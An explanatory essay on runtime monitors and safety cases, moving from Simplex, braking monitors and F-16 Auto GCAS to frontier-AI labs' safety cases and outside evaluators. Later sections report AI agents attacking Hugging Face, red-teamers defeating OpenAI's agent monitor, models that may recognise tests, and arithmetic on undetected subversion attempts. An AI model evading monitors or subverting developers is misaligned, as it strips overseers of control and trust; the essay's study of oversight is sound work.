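The best-known design for taking control away is Simplex. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, explain that engineers first devised it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. An untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, does the normal work. A much simpler safe controller can rescue the system or bring it to a halt. A runtime monitor, which is also conventional software, watches the system in use and switches between the two. It works roughly like this:

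1. Engineers define a safe region, which contains every state (such as a position and speed) that the system may be in.
2. Inside it they find a smaller recovery region. From any state in this region, the safe controller can always keep the system within the safe region.
3. During operation, the untrusted controller proposes a command many times a second.
4. The monitor works out whether the system could leave the recovery region. If not, the command goes through.
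5. If it could, the safe controller takes over. It hands control back only when a set condition holds, because rapid switching between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

Simplex thus switches controllers at the edge of the recovery region, according to the account of earlier designs in *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for driverless cars. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers need not have the same capabilities. The Shuttle's backup program had to be able to fly the vehicle to orbit or back to Earth, but a car's safe controller may only need to stop.

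Simplex is attractive because its guarantee does not depend on how the untrusted controller works. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), the proof gets no harder as that controller grows, and engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes. A team could therefore retrain the network without redoing the proof.

### A braking monitor

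Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, but no controller can save it, so the monitor has to act while the car can still stop.

Suppose a network is driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and full braking takes 8 metres per second off the speed every second. The car then needs 25 metres to stop. But a monitor that waits until the gap is 25 metres will act too late. It checks the gap only every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond. During that time the network may even be accelerating. If $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the total delay, $a$ the greatest acceleration and $b$ the braking rate, the monitor has to act when the gap falls to

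$$d = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b}.$$

With $\tau=0.4$ and $a=3$, this is about 36 metres. If the monitor waited until the obstacle was 25 metres away, the car could hit it at 48 km/h.

The formula works for any network because it assumes the worst command the network could give, but it depends on the brakes. On a wet road $b$ might be only 4, which raises $d$ to 64 metres. A monitor set for a dry road would then let the car hit the obstacle at up to 54 km/h. Engineers could use 64 metres in all weather, but then the monitor would sometimes brake hard when the car was already slowing normally for a queue. They can soften these interventions with a filter that replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one, though this takes more computing than a simple switch.

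This monitor can work because the example meets four conditions:

- Engineers can specify the unsafe region, which here means touching the obstacle.
- The monitor can observe how close the system is to it, from the gap and the speed.
- A safe fallback exists, which is to stand still.
- There is enough time to switch to the fallback.

### Flight control

The best field evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on F-16 fighters in 2014. The untrusted controller in this case is the pilot, who, like a learned component, cannot be verified. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

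Auto GCAS meets all four conditions. The danger is the ground, which the system locates with GPS and a digital map. The fallback is a simple manoeuvre that every pilot knows. The system keeps projecting that manoeuvre over the terrain ahead and acts when the projected path comes too close to the ground. To set the timing, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They judged from the results that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

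The U.S. Air Force reports that testing, which ended in 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. Ground collisions had caused about half of all F-16 losses and three-quarters of pilot deaths.

For learned controllers, the published evidence consists mostly of demonstrations. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) describes a monitor that compared a network's plan for avoiding other aircraft with a backup planner's and chose between them. The team also tried it with a deliberately defective network, but Cofer gives no figures for how often the monitor stepped in or failed to. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) checked the backup controller's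 safety during operation instead of proving it in advance, so the backup could be a network too. They proved that this prevents collisions in a mathematical model of groups of F-16s, even when the controllers occasionally give unsafe commands.

The test record of Auto GCAS also helps show how much assurance the learned part would still need. If the network needs rescuing $D$ times per flight hour and each rescue fails with probability $P$, the accident rate is $D \times P$. Suppose a monitor and its fallback had passed 1,670 realistic trials. By the 3/n formula, $P$ would be below about 1 in 560. To keep accidents below one in 10 million hours, the usual limit for a hazardous failure, the network could need rescuing at most once in about 18,000 hours. A team could demonstrate that with 54,000 hours of operation without a rescue, which would take 100 systems about three weeks, compared with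 34 years without the monitor.

This is a large saving, but it depends on the trials resembling the emergencies the network actually causes. The network's quality also still matters, because a network that needed rescuing every hour could crash once in 560 hours. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that a monitor should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

A monitor can also do harm. Apollo's delta-V monitor, a runtime monitor, switched off a working engine on its first flight. The requirements for Auto GCAS therefore put "do no harm" first and "do not interfere" second, ahead of preventing collisions. If the navigation equipment failed, for example, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it must not act when equipment it relies on has failed. False alarms are dangerous because they can lead pilots to turn the system off. One pilot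 told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough.

Shuttle methods are therefore most useful for the monitor, the switch and the safe controller. These are small conventional programs with specifications, so people can inspect them and trace their requirements. They also have to keep working when the software around the network fails. Nesti and colleagues ran the network and the safety functions under separate operating systems on one chip, with a small program called a hypervisor to keep them apart. Others have used seL4 for this kind of separation. If the network's output is late, the monitor can treat that as a failure and switch to the safe controller. Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a pendulum and a small rover, and report that the fallback helped to prevent failures caused by the learned component.

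### Perception

AFRL has also developed a version of its system that prevents collisions between aircraft. It did well in flight tests in 2017. In a description of the project from some time before the summer of 2022, AFRL said it still could not put the system into service because the aircraft had no suitable data link for sending each other their positions and speeds. Engineers had specified the danger and built the fallback, but the monitor could not reliably locate the other aircraft.

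This problem is worse for a pedestrian detector. The braking monitor needs the distance to the obstacle. If it gets that distance from the same network that drives the car, its input will show no obstacle whenever the network misses a pedestrian, and the car will not brake even though the monitor's calculation is correct.

Engineers can give the monitor its own sensor, such as a radar or a laser scanner. This helps because the monitor only has to detect whether something solid is in the way, which is easier than recognising what it is, as the network may have to do. But a laser scanner can't easily distinguish a child about to step off the kerb from a post of the same height. If the monitor brakes for both, the car will hardly move in a city. If it brakes for neither, it will not protect the child until she is in the road, when there may be too little time to stop. The airport sign detector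 is an easier case, because a monitor could compare the aircraft's position with a map of the closed taxiways.

*Certified Control* proposes a different division of work, in which the main controller must supply evidence that its command is safe and the monitor only checks that evidence. For instance, the network could submit laser readings from across the lane to show that the road is clear for 40 metres. The monitor would check that the readings are genuine and too close together for anyone to be standing between them, without having to recognise anything. This should work for showing whether solid objects are present, but it is hard to imagine similar evidence that a child will stay on the pavement.

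Another option is to monitor the network for signs of trouble, such as low confidence or an input unlike its training data. Nesti and colleagues leave such methods for future work. Monitoring could catch many errors, but it can't provide the kind of guarantee that the braking formula does, because a network can produce a wrong output with high confidence even for an ordinary picture.

Stopping is not always safe, either. A car that stops in a tunnel may cause a crash. Most aeroplanes can't stop at all, though Hobbs and colleagues suggest that they can circle in a clear area.

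### A general assistant

A general assistant meets the four conditions differently. Time is rarely a problem, because the company can hold back an answer for a second while a program checks it. The obvious fallback is to refuse, but refusing to draft a contract is much safer than refusing to answer someone whose child has just swallowed a cleaning product.

The main difficulty is specifying the unsafe region. A monitor can compare a speed with a limit, but nobody has a formula for deciding whether advice is harmful. A company can use a second model to judge the answers, which may stop many bad ones, but that model is also a learned component and needs its own assurance. The monitor also receives only the text, and whether advice does harm depends on what the reader does with it.

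The arrangement works better when the model acts through other software. Engineers could make an agent that handles invoices send every payment through a conventional program that refuses payments over £500 or to accounts not on an approved list. They could assure that program to a very high standard, and its limits would hold whatever the model did, but those limits would not stop the model from paying £400 to the wrong approved supplier. The fallback also needs thought, since halting an agent halfway through moving a database could leave the data in a worse state than letting it finish.

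### Checking a plan before use

Engineers have more time to check a learned system's output when it is a plan or design that nobody has to use immediately. The check can take hours, and if the output fails, people can discard it and do the work in the usual way.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used this approach on Mars in December 2025. Signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer a rover directly, so human planners normally lay out a route as waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives for which Anthropic's Claude models chose the waypoints instead. The models used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover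 and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

JPL's statement that the AI created the route without input from human route planners seems to describe only the first draft. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers supplied data and experience from years of driving, reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In one place, they adjusted the route because ground-level pictures, which the model had not been given, showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly. Neither organisation reports whether the simulation would have caught this. Sand is a serious danger, since the earlier rover Spirit got stuck in it in 2009 and never got out.

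Two successful drives are weak evidence about the model's reliability, because even if they count as independent trials, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78 percent. They are better evidence that a general-purpose model can contribute to a space mission without anyone assuring the whole model. The engineers needed confidence in only two short routes, and they had a simulator they already used every day, staff who knew the terrain, and a rover that could steer around obstacles between waypoints. NASA's launch-day ascent tables had similar protection. Anthropic says the engineers expect the method to halve planning time, so the checks evidently don't cancel out the benefit.

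Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, applied the same principle to a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI system wrote the program that defined the part's shape, and the program had to pass 23 automatic checks before the analysis could use it. It passed all of them at the first attempt. The calculated stresses later looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that a finer calculation would give the same result, so the procedure referred the question to an engineer instead of recording a pass. Tan ran only this one case, which shows that such a procedure is workable but not how often it would stop a bad design.

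Having several models check each other's work would be cheaper, but their agreement may be weak evidence that the work is correct. Tan cites research that found substantially correlated errors among more than 350 language models, even between large models from different companies. Separately written conventional programs can also fail together, as Butler and Finelli warned in 1993.

### Programs that come with a proof

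The strictest check is possible when the model's output is a program. A person writes a formal specification, and the model writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A proof checker, which is conventional software, then accepts or rejects the proof. Nobody has to trust the model, and the program is ordinary code that people can also inspect and test, as they did with PASS.

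In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) tried this on 12,504 specifications in three languages. Language models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, and Dafny finds much of the proof automatically, so the figures aren't a fair comparison of the languages. They also go out of date quickly, as the best result on another set of Dafny tasks rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

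A low success rate matters less here than for a pedestrian detector, because the checker rejects the failures. Each failure uses some computing time, whereas people spent years on the proof of seL4. People's time now goes mainly into the specification, and models are not yet a safe substitute there. In *VERINA* (2025), Ye and colleagues also had models write the specification from an English description. In the first published results, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61 percent of the tasks and a correct proof for under 4 percent at the first attempt. Only 51 percent of its specifications allowed every right answer and no wrong ones. Newer models should do much better on the proofs, because they can use the checker's error messages to try again. No such checker exists for the specification, because it can only be judged against what people meant.

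Suppose the specification for the braking monitor requires it to brake whenever the gap is below $d$. A program that brakes all the time provably satisfies this. Adding "and only then" to the specification rules out this program. But if the engineers calculated $d$ for a dry road, the proof will still be valid when the car slides into an obstacle in the rain. Tan separates the question of whether the checker is sound from the question of whether the formal statement captures the requirement, because evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

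A proof can also leave out the data a program reads. Shaw recalls that on 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had validated its code in February and regarded the file as mere data. A proof about the code would have prevented the crash only if the specification had covered every file the program might receive, including faulty ones.

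## Independent review and safety cases for general-purpose models

Tests, proofs and monitors can each supply part of the evidence for a system, but somebody has to judge whether the evidence as a whole is good enough. NASA involved people other than the Shuttle's programmers in that judgement. At each contractor, people who had not written the software checked it, a separate company checked some of it again, and managers had to sign off on it before a flight.

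### Independence on the Shuttle

IBM's verifiers still worked for the same company as its programmers. After the Challenger accident, NASA added independent verification and validation (IV&V), a check by an outside contractor. The Rogers Commission, a National Research Council committee, a House committee and the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had called for more independent oversight.

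By 1992 the Shuttle Program Office planned to drop IV&V. It cost $3.2 million a year out of about $100 million, according to the National Research Council, and the office argued that it did not reduce risk enough to justify the money. At the PASS group's cost per person, $3.2 million would have paid for about 24 people. If a Shuttle was worth $4 billion, as Fishman put it, and flew an average of 4.5 times a year, IV&V would have covered its cost in vehicles alone by lowering the chance of a loss by 1 in 5,600 per flight. NASA later estimated the total software risk during ascent at 1 in 4,400, so the office's argument was not absurd. But nobody could measure such a small reduction, and the IV&V contractor's four reports of potentially fatal problems between PASS and the backup program suggest it was finding problems others had missed.

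NASA asked the council for advice, and a committee chaired by Nancy Leveson concluded that the software process was not adequate without IV&V. NASA then made it a permanent part of the programme. The committee also distinguished three kinds of independence:

- technical, meaning that the reviewers have their own tools and did not help to develop the software
- managerial, meaning that they choose what to examine and how
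- financial, meaning that nobody in the programme controls their budget

The contractor had good technical independence but little managerial or financial independence. Its money and instructions came from the office whose work it was checking, and the software control board decided which functions it could investigate. The committee wanted NASA to move responsibility for IV&V outside the Shuttle programme and the centres that developed its software. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, the accident board made a similar recommendation for the whole vehicle, calling for a technical authority that headquarters would fund directly and that had no responsibility for cost or schedule.

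Leveson's committee was more worried about safety analysis. Engineers had analysed the software's hazards while developing the Shuttle, but they paid less attention to them once it was flying. Nobody traced the vehicle's hazards to software requirements. A reviewer looking at a change to the interconnect routine, for example, had no list showing that the routine could contribute to a loss of propellant to the steering jets. The programme could accept a potentially fatal hazard without the control board or the local safety office evaluating it. NASA had assigned one civil servant to software safety, which the committee thought was only enough for attending meetings. Leveson nevertheless wrote in the foreword to the National Research Council's report that the committee had found the software and its procedures "in the main, excellent".

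Before each flight, NASA's managers and contractors signed a certificate of flight readiness at a formal review. Signed approval did not protect Challenger's crew. On the night before that launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected to the advice. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a vice president in Utah signed it instead and the launch went ahead.

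### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It explains why people are confident in the system, whereas a certificate shows only who was confident. British regulators have long required safety cases in hazardous industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, is the best-known method for building a safety case for learned components. It has six stages: deciding the component's part in the safety of the system, writing its safety requirements, preparing data, training the model, verifying it, and installing it. At each stage the team fills in a standard pattern of argument, so it builds the safety case while it develops the component.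 If a test fails, the team may have to change the data or even the requirements.

The main example is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The engineers start with a requirement written without reference to machine learning: from 50 metres away, the detector must identify people on or near the crossing in their correct positions. They then translate it into quantities they can measure in an image. For example, the detector must place a feature within five pixels of its true position, and the box it draws around a person may be at most 10 percent larger than necessary in any dimension. With a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over 60 degrees, five pixels at 50 metres is about 15 centimetres. Experts can judge whether that is accurate enough, or engineers can simulate a car whose detector only just meets the limits and see whether it stops in time.

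A much simplified case, with invented results, might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Missing at most 1 person in 1,000 approaches is safe enough | Expert review and simulations of the whole car | The car's hazard analysis is correct |
| The data represent the streets where the car will drive | Counts of images by light, weather and type of pedestrian, and a second check of the labels | The streets will not change much this year |
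| The team trained the model properly | Code inspections and records of every training run | The inspectors did not miss a serious bug |
| The model meets the limit | No misses in 3,000 approaches that the developers had never seen | The approaches are independent |
| It works equally well in the car | Tests with the car's own camera and processor | The camera stays clean and aligned |

To make this argument, the team only has to specify the behaviour on which safety depends. It does not have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels or specify what the detector should do with every image. Mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian, for example, may not matter, because the car should brake for both. Different kinds of evidence can support different claims, and a critic can see which assumption to attack.

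The missing specification is still a problem. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people want from a component and what they write down, and they consider a complete set of safety requirements very hard to produce. For example, they suggest requiring the detector to identify the presence of any person with an accuracy of at least 0.93. If accuracy means the share of all images classified correctly, a detector that never reported anyone would pass a test in which only 5 percent of the images contained a person. They do warn against relying on a single measure.

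A case with many claims can also look stronger than it is. Suppose a reviewer is 95 percent confident in each of the five claims. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is $0.95^5$, or about 77 percent. If the reviewer doesn't know how the doubts are related, the chance could be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent. Adding another necessary claim can never increase the chance that all the claims are true, but adding evidence for a weak claim can.

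Leveson raised a more serious objection in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and she wanted them to look for ways it could be unsafe instead. Something like this happened with the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod. In 2006, one of these patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved in the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe anyway.

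Engineers writing a safety case can favour evidence that the system is safe. This is a good reason to give the case to people whose job is to look for flaws in it, as the Shuttle's independent testers did with each software release. It is a weaker reason to do without a safety case, because engineers who never write down their argument can have the same bias, and a reviewer will find it harder to notice.

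### OpenAI's safety cases for training

AMLAS was written mainly for components that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in use. It also takes the system's safety requirements and an acceptable level of risk as given. The developer of a general-purpose model has neither, because the model is not part of any one system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) nevertheless proposed that developers of the most capable models use safety cases to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or release.

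In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new abilities bring new complexity.

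Some of the guidelines resemble Shuttle practice. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers would review each case, including a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. OpenAI would also be able to trace every use it had made of a misaligned model, such as generating data for another model. This resembles the Shuttle team's search for similar faults. The company would record dissenting views and investigate the root causes of incidents.

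The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to use inside or outside the company. By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

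A veto is useful only if the people who hold it are free to use it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported that in July OpenAI had put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety. The chief research officer wanted the teams more closely involved in developing models, which could help them find problems earlier. But under this arrangement, the head of safety may have to veto a project run by the department she reports to. She has little of what the 1993 committee called managerial independence.

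The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* describes emails in which two employees warned executives that new models were not being monitored properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could be released on time. This exchange is uncomfortably similar to the one before Challenger's launch. Months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes security reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

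### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing for its assessment of how dangerous its models are in several areas. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development (METR, 2026). METR had already reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and says Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy for that review.

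For the February review, METR saw more than the published text. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This is far more than a customer sees. But METR was mostly checking an argument that Anthropic had written, whereas the Shuttle's independent contractor could analyse the code with its own tools.

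The reviews also take time. According to its list of updates, METR published its assessments of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Such a review can improve the next report, and it may embarrass the company if the reviewers find a bad argument, but it cannot certify that a model is ready when people are already using it.

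The company makes the final decision on whether to release a model. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes internal governance committees that reviewed the most serious risks at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but METR still cannot block a release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. Six people from METR received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what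 METR publishes, though it can require redactions in a few defined categories, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction was unjustified.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains. But banks don't choose their examiners, who work for a public authority that can order changes at the bank, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement. On the committee's three tests, METR's team has good technical independence and, from what Anthropic has announced, more freedom to publish than the Shuttle's contractor needed. Anthropic says evaluators should also be financially independent. METR lacks a customer like NASA that receives its findings and can refuse the product.

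OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of four capable organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the promise. The projects are short, staff access is limited, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that only employees use. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

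The fourth organisation, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims that together look very much like the outline of a safety case:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not lead models to do so.
3. Models have not tried to do so while employees were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about doing so, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

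The claim about use by employees depends heavily on the claim about detection. If monitoring catches an attempt with probability $d$, then $k$ independent attempts all go undetected with probability $(1-d)^k$. A monitor that catches half of all attempts would miss three in a row about one time in eight, and OpenAI's records would then look the same as if no one had made an attempt.

In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, reported on three weeks of trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents for misbehaviour. METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. This was a good exercise, and OpenAI's decision to invite them suggests that it wanted more than reassurance. The vulnerabilities also show that a claim of reliable detection was not yet justified. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost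 OpenAI researchers their jobs*, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of its findings.

Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October. In a note quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and fear that the dismissals will discourage contact with outside reviewers. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but the dismissals may have the same effect on other employees either way. Under the November terms, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. The commercial secrets of the Shuttle's contractors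 caused a milder form of this problem.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but they do not have to pass an audit. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits from the same date, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

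The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by requiring a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models but allows exceptions, such as when a developer cannot find a suitable evaluator. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how it meets both the rules and the code. OpenAI notes that the framework covers models released to the public, but covers internally used models only in some cases.

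| | Who decides | Who else can stop it | What outsiders see | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle software | NASA | Organisations that refuse to certify it | NASA and its reviewers see code, tests and error records | Any departure from the requirements, graded by possible harm |
| OpenAI's training runs | OpenAI's senior managers | Nobody outside OpenAI | Whatever the agreements allow | Misalignment incidents, graded by severity |
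| Anthropic's models | Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic | A public report, and much more for METR | More risk than the report claims |
| Models under EU rules | The developer | The European Commission | Regulators can demand documents and access | A breach of the rules |

The Shuttle programme counted potentially fatal errors even if they had never caused harm. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi criticises OpenAI's guidelines for not treating a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident when something prevents it. Counting such attempts would be closer to the Shuttle's practice and would give developers many more cases to learn from.

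### An early discipline or an empty form

One can see these arrangements as an early stage of the Shuttle's discipline. The Shuttle had flown for years before NASA hired an independent reviewer, which it nearly dismissed soon afterwards. The Shuttle's software was very good even though its hazard records were poor and its safety offices were weak. OpenAI copied several of the useful habits within months of a serious incident, and it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies are also starting to discuss common rules. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports OpenAI's argument that standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

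The opposing view is that the companies have kept the form of a safety case but lack the evidence it needs. A manager who certified PASS relied on specifications, inspections and years of error records, whereas a manager who approves a training run has test results from a model that may recognise tests, and reports from a monitor that two outsiders could defeat in three weeks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent" and want to rethink its foundations. Their criticism does not reflect a dislike of safety cases, since Habli also helped to write AMLAS.

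The optimistic view seems right about the organisations, since companies could give reviewers a separate budget, let them choose what to examine, and require their signature before a release without any new science. It is less certain that they will. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) described an OpenAI proposal that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. It would partly measure capability by how well a model predicts text, using figures that nobody outside OpenAI can yet verify.

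The sceptics seem right about the evidence, at least for now. Better organisation cannot produce a list of everything a general assistant might do wrong, but it could help developers build the kind of measured record that the PASS group had. For example, a developer might claim in a safety case that a monitor catches at least 95 percent of attempts to evade it. Outside evaluators could plant 60 disguised attempts, and if the monitor caught them all, that would support the claim with 95 percent confidence for attempts of that kind. The next model may well try to evade the monitor in a different way, so the evaluators would have to keep changing their attempts and publish how often earlier claims proved wrong.
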